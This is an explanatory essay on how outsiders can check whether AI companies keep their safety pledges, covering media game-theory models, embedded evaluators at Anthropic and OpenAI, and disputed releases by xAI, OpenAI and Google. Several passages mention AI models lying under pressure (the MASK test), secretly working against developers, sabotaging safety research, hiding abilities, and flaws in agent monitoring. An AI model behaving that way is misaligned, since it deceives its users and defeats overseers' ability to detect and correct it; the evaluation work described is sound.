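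Neither company denied the report in the replies that Mills printed. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. The lack of a denial makes the story only slightly more credible, because companies often avoid discussing unreleased products.

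The report does not show that either company broke a pledge. Many safety frameworks require a company to hold back a model that seems unsafe. But the Seoul promise also covers development, so the useful follow-up questions are which models crossed a threshold, who decided to keep training or using them, and what safeguards were in place.

Congress could ask those questions. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price in early trading on the day of the report, but nobody has shown that the report caused the fall.

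### Can publicity replace a regulator?

Two papers from 2025 use game theory to study whether the media can act as a "soft regulator", making unsafe AI unprofitable by exposing it. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which safe products cost more to make and customers cannot tell which ones are safe. Each customer either always buys, never buys, follows a free source that is no better than chance, or pays for a source that investigates. Over time, developers and customers copy what has worked well for others like them.

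Let s be the share of customers who follow the careful source, a its accuracy, b what a developer gains from a sale, and c the extra cost of making the product safe. The source recommends a safe developer with probability a and an unsafe one with probability 1 − a. Being safe therefore pays when

s(2a − 1)b > c.

With values the paper uses (a = 0.9, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1), safety is worthwhile for a company once about 31 percent of customers follow the careful source. If the source's accuracy drops to 70 percent, about 63 percent of customers have to follow it. At 60 percent accuracy, safety is not worthwhile even if all of them do.

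Good reporting can also reduce demand for itself. Suppose customers gain 0.4 from a safe product, lose 0.8 from an unsafe one and pay 0.05 for a careful news source. Once more than about 88 percent of developers are safe, customers do better by buying without checking the news. When they stop checking, careless developers return, and careful reporting becomes worth paying for again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found this cycle in both their equations and their simulations.

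They also found that safe development collapses if reporting is too unreliable, or if investigation or safety costs too much. The outcome also depends on where the market starts. In one set of calculations, 38.6 percent of more than a million starting mixes ended with every developer acting unsafely and no customers buying. The market could escape that state in simulations where players occasionally tried something new at random.

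*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds regulators and treats journalists as having their own interests. In the model, a media outlet can either pay to investigate, which always gives it the right answer, or guess. It gains reputation when it is right and loses some when it is wrong. If guesses are wrong half the time, and the outlet gains 1 for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, then investigating is worth at most 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1. The outlet will therefore pay for an investigation that costs 0.5 but not for one that costs 5.

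In this model, regulators make little effort if the media successfully investigate developers, because customers already avoid unsafe products. If the media investigate the regulators instead, regulators have more reason to do their job. Balabanova and colleagues also had two language models play all four roles. The results partly matched the theory, but they are weak evidence about how real newspapers behave. The researchers mainly recommend that developers and regulators be more open, which would make investigations cheaper.

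The models explain quite well why the exit agreements were easier to expose than the computing pledge. Former employees already had the agreements, while only OpenAI had the full computing figures. The models fit catastrophic risks less well. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues count only harm to the product's user, who can avoid it by not buying. If an AI model helps someone make a weapon, people who have never used it cannot protect themselves that way. A boycott also does little about an AI model that the company hasn't released.

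### What reporters miss

Companies control much of what reporters see. In 2019 OpenAI invited the journalist Karen Hao into its offices, and Greg Brockman told her it had never given anyone so much access. Staff escorted her everywhere and kept her out of some floors and meetings, and a security guard had her photograph in case she wandered, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din culisele companiei lui Sam Altman*. Hao learned more from hundreds of later conversations with former employees and people close to Altman. She says internal messages produced years later in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI confirmed much of what she had found.

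Leakers also have motives. The New Yorker investigation drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Both men later founded rival companies. Notes made at the time are usually more reliable than memories, but the people who write them choose what to record. A reporter should ask for the whole document and look for witnesses with no stake in a competitor.

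A company's rebuttal can be informative if it is specific. Piper could test Altman's claim that he did not know about the equity provision, but could not have tested a statement that OpenAI takes safety seriously. Readers should check whether the company denies the reported fact, disputes its meaning or answers a different question. They should also look for later corrections, because the first story is often the only one people remember.

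Slow lapses get less attention than dramatic ones. By one source's account, the superalignment team was short of computing power from the start, but Fortune's exposé came only after the team's leaders resigned, ten months into the pledge. A refused budget request makes a weak story on its own, as does a missed climate target, which the press hardly ever reports. Reporters can correct for this by putting a pledge's deadlines in their calendars when the company announces it, such as July 2027 for OpenAI's 20 percent pledge.

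## Let outside evaluators look inside

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment work first. The company also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research into more capable ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts.

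An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to its models, records and staff, could check both dates. Planning documents from before the announcement would show whether Anthropic had ever meant to start in November. Computer logs would show when it started, and could show who used a new model in its first 14 days. The evaluator would find it harder to check the exemption for alignment, security and safety work, because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

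### What evaluators can check from inside

Outside testers have usually had access to little besides the model. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, the model's raw chain of thought and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. This access helps testers measure what a model can do but reveals little about whether the company followed its own rules while building it.

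Testers may not get to examine the version that customers will use. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's defences against misuse for hacking. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

With access to records and staff, an evaluator could check many pledges that outsiders can't.

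| Pledge | What outsiders usually have | What an embedded evaluator could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Run a full set of safety tests | A summary in the system card | Complete results, including tests that the company cut short or left out |
| Hold back a model that crosses a threshold | The absence of a release | Results for unreleased models, and records of who decided what |
| Give safety research a share of computing power | The company's own statement | Allocation records, and what the company counts as safety research |
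| Protect staff who speak up | Mostly accounts from people who have left | Current staff, if they can talk in private |

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows how access can change a conclusion. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, but the scores for unreleased models ruled that out.

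Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' study alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This was her own view, and Anthropic said it would publish its own account of where it stood. But outsiders can seldom even argue about whether a company has reached one of its thresholds.

An evaluator with access can also contradict the company. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered the danger from AI that automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence. METR had seen unpublished material, so Anthropic could not easily dismiss the criticism as uninformed.

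### Who chooses the questions, the records and the staff

A company can give an evaluator thousands of files and still hide a problem if it chooses the files. Suppose it has records of 1,000 test runs, and the model misbehaved in 20 of them. An evaluator who reads 100 records picked at random has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. If the evaluator reads only 10, the chance falls to 18 percent. If the company picks the records, the chance can be zero even if the evaluator reads 900.

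The same problem arises when the company chooses which staff an evaluator can interview. Those staff may answer honestly but not know what a colleague on another team would have said. The evaluator therefore needs to be able to approach anyone, and staff need to be able to contact the evaluator without their managers finding out.

Evaluators may also need to keep their own questions secret, because a company that knows the test can train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers on an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Keeping the prompts secret protects the test but does not help check a pledge about how the company behaves.

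### How long evaluators stay

METR and Redwood Research have already tried working inside OpenAI. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days, according to Mother Jones, or at most 18 person-days of work. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they admitted in their report had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

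In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. But OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that "never left the premises", according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI later told them it had fixed the flaws they found that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A short visit can identify flaws, but evaluators have to return to check whether the company has kept a pledge to fix them.

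### Who pays

Evaluators who depend on a company for money or future invitations have a reason to be lenient. On 18 September more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting minimum conditions for independence. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes the letter as a response to the companies' offers of access. Under the letter's conditions, evaluators should not belong to frontier AI companies, be governed by them, or have other significant business with them. They should also accept no reward that depends on their findings, though the letter does not rule out a fixed fee.

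The same day, Anthropic announced that its first partner, the consulting company Accenture, would evaluate its models. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly but thinks the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Even an honest evaluator could find it awkward to publish a damning report on a partner in a venture of that size.

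METR pays for its own work at Anthropic and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Readers can best judge that independence by reading what METR has published about Anthropic, including the unfavourable review of the company's risk report.

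### Who can redact or block the report

Companies can control what the public learns even after an evaluator has seen everything. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. In the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

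Secret redactions are worse than visible ones because readers don't know that anything is missing. In the study of Anthropic's research speed, the redactions were visible but extensive. According to a German reprint of METR's report (uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on what was removed. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

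Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to speed up too. That reason is plausible, since faster rivals would add to the risk METR was studying. Even with the redactions, METR published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic, two weeks before the company's shares began trading. But readers who doubt METR's estimate have little way to test it.

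### The promises of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and the way it trains them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control.

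The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman's much shorter reply: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He added that OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes his phrase as "employee-like access", which Amodei had also used.

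The table compares these promises with what followed. Anthropic's terms for METR come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Most of OpenAI's terms come from the announcements that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Term | Promised on 12 September | Anthropic's terms for METR, 15 October | OpenAI's agreements, 16 November |
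|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Both companies: "employee-like access" | Laptops, offices and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | "Some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the assessment; no access to Slack, the staff messaging system |
| Duration | Anthropic: "ongoing" | Anthropic compares the arrangement to permanent inspectors in banks | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027. METR: one large training run to start with |
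| Choice of interviewees | Anthropic: the same access as its risk teams | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Apollo: staff whom OpenAI has approved, though it can ask for others |
| Redaction | Anthropic: no editorial control | Narrow categories only; METR can dispute redactions in public | Apollo: OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect |
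| Publication | Anthropic: evaluators may publish their findings | METR needs no prior approval | Apollo: two reports, with limits on what staff have told it. Transluce: no public results on models used only in-house |

### What Anthropic has delivered

Anthropic delivered most of what it promised within five weeks. Six METR employees now work inside the company, and METR says its report will describe the scope, access and other limits of its work.

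These terms could have been different. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a source said that Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

Excluding model architecture leaves a real gap, because a model's design can affect how dangerous it is. METR is also the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, does narrow reviews and needs permission to publish. The middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval. The work with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is at an early stage, although ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic promised its evaluators access "comparable to an employee's".

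Six people also cannot examine everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. The number of evaluators would be a good indicator to follow because outsiders can count them.

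The study of research speed began before the new arrangement and is separate from it, so its heavy redactions do not break the new terms. They do show what to check in METR's first report as an embedded evaluator, namely whether Anthropic keeps its redactions to the narrow categories when a finding hurts its business. If it does, the right to publish is very valuable.

### What OpenAI has delivered

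OpenAI changed its wording before it signed anything. Later in September, it described evaluations with a clearly agreed scope and "proportionate" access, within legal, security and intellectual property limits, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. Employees don't usually have to negotiate their access for each investigation. Mikita Balesni, one of the safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed, recalls hearing evaluators bargain for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they had to, given what Altman had promised.

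The four agreements of 16 November cover very different work. A six-person team from Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models as they train, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will publish some of its findings.

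Critics object most to the limits on whom the evaluators can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees at all. If someone not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who thinks the company is hiding something probably won't want to report it that way.

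Apollo also cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate.

Mother Jones adds that OpenAI often approves each member of the evaluators' teams. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, called METR's assignment "extremely narrow", and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. Calvin still thinks the projects are a reasonable first step.

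The most important criticism for checking pledges comes from Mowshowitz, who says that none of the four projects is meant to find out whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was the first job Amodei gave evaluators. More access would not fix this. Apollo could read every file it asked for, answer all its questions well, and still not know whether OpenAI ran the tests in its framework.

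OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase. It told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI has a legitimate worry about secrets, especially since METR also works inside Anthropic.

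Some of this defence is persuasive. If all six members of Apollo's team work full-time for four months, they will spend about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. They may learn more by checking a few well-chosen claims than by exploring the company as an employee could. The agreements may also satisfy the White House Accord, which asks only for an outside assessment of a company's controls. But Altman promised employee-like access, and evaluators who can't read staff messages or talk freely to staff don't have it. If OpenAI means this as a first phase, it could publish a date by which evaluators will get the rest of that access.

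### Proposals for lasting arrangements

Both companies can still choose their evaluators and rewrite the terms when an agreement ends. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about whether developers can control their models. Several proposals would make access less dependent on each company's goodwill.

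In October METR proposed terms that any developer could adopt. Evaluators would interview staff in private, publish promptly, and tell readers about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, they would ideally get the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same question. This definition of "employee-like" is useful because it ties access to the question under study, so a company doesn't have to open every file. METR also wanted to analyse incidents inside companies, which would help show whether a company reports them as it promised.

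Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026. The organisation wants AI to have auditors similar to those in other industries, who would read confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Its founding paper, with 47 co-authors, defines four AI Assurance Levels, according to MINT Research. At present each company describes its arrangement in its own terms, and nearly all call the access "deep". Agreed levels would help readers tell a six-week look at one set of tests from a continuing examination of the whole company.

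Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that industry and governments should create a standard for developing AI safely, and Amodei made the same case by video. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it wants to turn its experience into practices that governments, companies and independent assessors can use in different countries. It is pursuing this through several existing forums and a newer one, Appia.

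A common standard would stop each company from defining safety for itself, but companies that write it together may only require what they all already do. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned that a handful of organisations should not control oversight. A standards body would be more credible if people with no stake in the companies held most of the votes.

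Legislation would take the choice away from the companies. In his second essay, of 30 November, Amodei asks Congress to require audits and embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and to leave states free to go further in most areas (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Illinois adopted a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

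A yearly audit and a permanent evaluator would catch different things. A company can prepare for an auditor's visit, and a new model may be introduced and retired between visits. A permanent evaluator sees how the company works in ordinary weeks, but may come to share the staff's assumptions. The bigger advantage of the Illinois approach is that the law requires the audits, so a company can't end them because they are inconvenient.

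### Auditing a weak standard

If an auditor found that Cohere followed every line of its safety framework, the company would have proved that it was honest. Its safeguards might still be poor, because Stelling and colleagues graded that framework lowest.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, distinguishes two kinds of outside assessment. In a confirmatory assessment, the outsider checks how the developer carried out its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the outsider applies independent methods. A company that advertises an independent review may have had only a confirmatory assessment, which takes the company's framework as given.

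Confirmatory work is still useful despite this objection. Anyone who wants to know whether a company kept its word needs this kind of check, and can rarely get it at present. An audit also makes vague wording harder to maintain, because an auditor who has to decide whether safeguards are "appropriate" must ask the company what it means by the word. If the published report includes the company's answer, outsiders can criticise the standard itself.

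It matters a lot whether evaluators may comment on the standard as well as apply it. METR did both when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, judging the argument itself as well as whether Anthropic had written one. Auditors should report separately whether the company followed its rules and whether those rules would keep the risk low.

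## Decide whether the promise was kept, reinterpreted or withdrawn

People can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a company kept its word. The company may have delivered six months late, dropped the promise after giving notice, or insisted that it never promised what readers thought. These cases deserve different verdicts, because a company that runs late will probably behave differently next time from one that rewrites its promises.

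| Verdict | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The company did everything the wording required, on time | Anthropic's goal of finding weaknesses in its own safeguards, on its own evidence |
| Kept late | It did everything, but after the deadline | xAI's safety framework, six months late |
| Broken | The wording required something, the company did not do it, and no escape clause applied | xAI's limit on dishonest models, on the available evidence |
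| Reinterpreted | The company acted on a narrower reading of its words than readers had | OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Amended | It openly changed or withdrew the pledge before acting against it | Anthropic's pledge to pause |
| Lapsed | It left the pledge unfulfilled and neither announced nor explained this | Mistral's missing safety framework |
| Cannot be determined | The deciding evidence is private or missing | Google's tests of Deep Think |

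A lapsed promise is also a broken one in ordinary speech, but the separate label "lapsed" means that the company broke it without saying so.

The verdict depends on which version of the pledge applied on the day the company acted, and whether its conditions applied that day. If the company did not do what that version required, the next step is to check for an escape clause, and then for an amendment the company had already published. A policy change made the day before a launch counts as an amendment, but if the company waits until the day after, it has already broken the policy.

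Some promises are kept late with little harm. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a set of model tests three days after a three-month deadline. It said the extra time had made the tests better, and its next policy lengthened the interval to six months. A system card published three weeks after a model's release is a worse failure, because people have already used the model without it.

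Even a public amendment can be suspiciously convenient. In May 2025, the month Anthropic activated its Level 3 safeguards, it also narrowed what they had to achieve. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves Anthropic's security had to stop, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people misusing a model, which did not depend on an employee stealing it. That may well be right, but a company that weakens a requirement just before having to meet it should expect people to ask whether it could have met the original.

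### When a company says its words meant less

Reinterpretation is the hardest verdict to reach, because the company denies that it has changed anything. These questions help:

1. Did the company state the narrower reading before it needed it?
2. Does the text support that reading?
3. Does the company benefit from the reading now?

The text of the promise counts most. If it clearly supports the company's reading, the company kept its promise and its critics misread it. If it clearly rules out that reading, the company broke its promise, even if it sincerely believes otherwise. The other two questions help when the text could support either reading.

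Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, since that party could have been clearer. The same rule suits safety pledges, which companies draft alone. Anthropic's 2025 policy instead said that where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of its chief executive or the official in charge of the policy, and try to clarify the wording in the next version. A company needs a rule like this to get its work done, but outsiders have no reason to adopt it.

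The fact that a reading benefits the company is, on its own, weak evidence that the company reinterpreted its promise. Companies seldom argue about wording when nothing is at stake, so nearly every disputed reading benefits them. The evidence is stronger if the company first mentioned the reading on the day it needed it.

### Three disputed releases

The Midas Project has accused three companies of breaking their own frameworks when they released models. Gallagher describes the accusations and the companies' replies.

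| Release | What the framework required | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | No deployment of a model that lies more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK | The model was designed for coding, so the limit did not apply |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Safeguards against misalignment for a model rated "High" for cybersecurity, as the Midas Project reads it | The wording was "ambiguous", and the safeguards were only for models that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods) |
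| Google's updated Deep Think, February 2026 | Evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance" | The existing evaluations applied; later, Google said it had also run additional ones |

The xAI dispute is the simplest because the pledge sets a numerical limit. MASK tests whether a model under pressure will state things it does not believe. xAI published a limit of 50 percent on MASK in August 2025 and a week later released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent.

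xAI's reply fails all three questions. It relied on the purpose of the model, which the rule as Gallagher describes it does not mention. xAI could have exempted coding models when it wrote the framework, since it must have known that it was about to release one. And without the exemption it could not have released the model.

The exemption isn't obviously sensible either. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is greater with models that act on their own, and a programmer who leaves such a model to work alone depends on it to report honestly what it did. Honesty therefore matters in a coding model, even if it may seem to have fewer occasions to lie than a chatbot. On this evidence, xAI broke its pledge.

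Gallagher adds that xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with an "honesty rate" of 49 percent, just below the limit. This is presumably the rate of dishonesty, because a model that was honest only 49 percent of the time could be over the limit. If so, xAI kept to the limit that time.

OpenAI's disputed safeguards are supposed to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI gave its narrower reading in the safety report released with the model. Nobody outside the company could therefore challenge that reading before the release. The report was also hard to follow. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that the measures might not appear to meet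 the framework's standard.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense, since a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But a rule can be sensible without being in the written plan. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. He thought OpenAI should have either updated the plan before the release or admitted that it had not followed it.

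Even if OpenAI read the text correctly, it still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no definitive test for this, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the highest scores on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI therefore kept its pledge only if it was right about both the wording and the model. A reader who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that OpenAI was right about the wording, and a 70 percent chance that it was right about the model, should put the chance that it kept the pledge at 28 percent (0.4 × 0.7).

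OpenAI reinterpreted this promise, though there is a good case for calling it broken. In its favour, OpenAI disclosed the gap and gave its reasons, which a company trying to hide a breach would avoid. But it also wrote the framework whose wording it calls unclear, and it settled the doubt in favour of a launch.

This dispute is also a legal one, because California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In February the state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If such a case went to court, the court could decide what the framework's wording means, which rarely happens with a voluntary pledge.

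**Google.** Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini spends longer reasoning about a problem. The 12 February version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that gap may come from the extra reasoning time, so the previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer comparison. Puzzle scores are also weak evidence of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. But Google's clause covers any "material increase in performance", and a gap of more than 50 points seems material.

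When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, Google's name for a system card. Based on the timing, the Midas Project reasonably suspects that Deep Think had already been using this new model.

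The clause, as Gallagher quotes it, requires evaluations but does not mention publishing them. Google kept its promise if it ran suitable tests before the launch, even if Deep Think used a new model, but probably broke it if it relied on tests of an older model. Outsiders have only the spokesperson's word, so the verdict is "cannot be determined". Google could settle this by naming the underlying model and publishing the dates and results of the additional tests.

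### What Anthropic promised about pausing

Gallagher calls Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier AI company had made. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the first version, from September 2023, said that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures.

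By May 2025 the company had turned this into a procedure. If a model needed Level 3 safeguards and Anthropic could not provide them immediately, executives could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If the interim measures were inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the required security was in place. In the policy, Anthropic predicted that it would rarely need the stronger steps.

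The pledge had an escape clause from the beginning, and the second version extended it to a more ordinary situation. Williams and Freund explain that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. Under the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to act.

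Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this arrangement.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training if the required security is not in place | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Stronger future safeguards | Anthropic's own requirements, with an escape clause | Recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone |
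| Security against theft by states | Required once AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | Part of the industry recommendations |
| AI that can replace a junior researcher | A written case that Anthropic has reduced the risk from misaligned models to acceptable levels | No separate threshold and no such requirement |
| Existing Level 3 protections | Required | Still promised, whatever rivals do |
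| Public reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards when Anthropic releases a model | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It then needs a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but this requirement lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, and it must match those safeguards before it continues.

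These conditions leave out the case that worries people most, a close race in which one company is careless. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all within three months of a highly capable model, and one rival is careless. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it is not clearly ahead and its rivals are not all careful. Such a race is quite likely, since Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

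The new version also changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. The old policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic now doesn't have to delay if it can't establish what its rivals are doing, and it admits that it will often lack this information.

### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic's risk reports cover every model it has released and any in-house model that it thinks poses significant additional risk. In these reports, Anthropic must explain why the benefits of continuing justify the dangers. It must also acknowledge when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if it thinks the model adds little to the danger from other developers' models. If that comparison is a major factor in a decision to continue, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that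 elects most of the board, must both approve the report.

Some of these duties are easy to check, such as publishing a report within six months of the last one. Others depend heavily on the company's judgment. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could produce as much AI progress in one year as occurred in two average years from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic decides whether a model meets that definition. Ajeya Cotra thinks one already does, so the rule could matter soon.

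Anthropic's roadmap included a non-binding goal to find ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for finding them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, by building an automated system and comparing the system's findings with those from bounties run between April and September.

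That goal counts as kept. It was a real research problem, and Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed. But Anthropic designed the comparison and judged the result itself. The goal also didn't require the company to delay a product, so it is not much of a substitute for the old pledge.

### A separate document for California

Anthropic supported SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which requires a safety framework. Just before the law took effect, the company met this requirement with a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, instead of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher writes that the new document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would therefore probably find that Anthropic had followed it.

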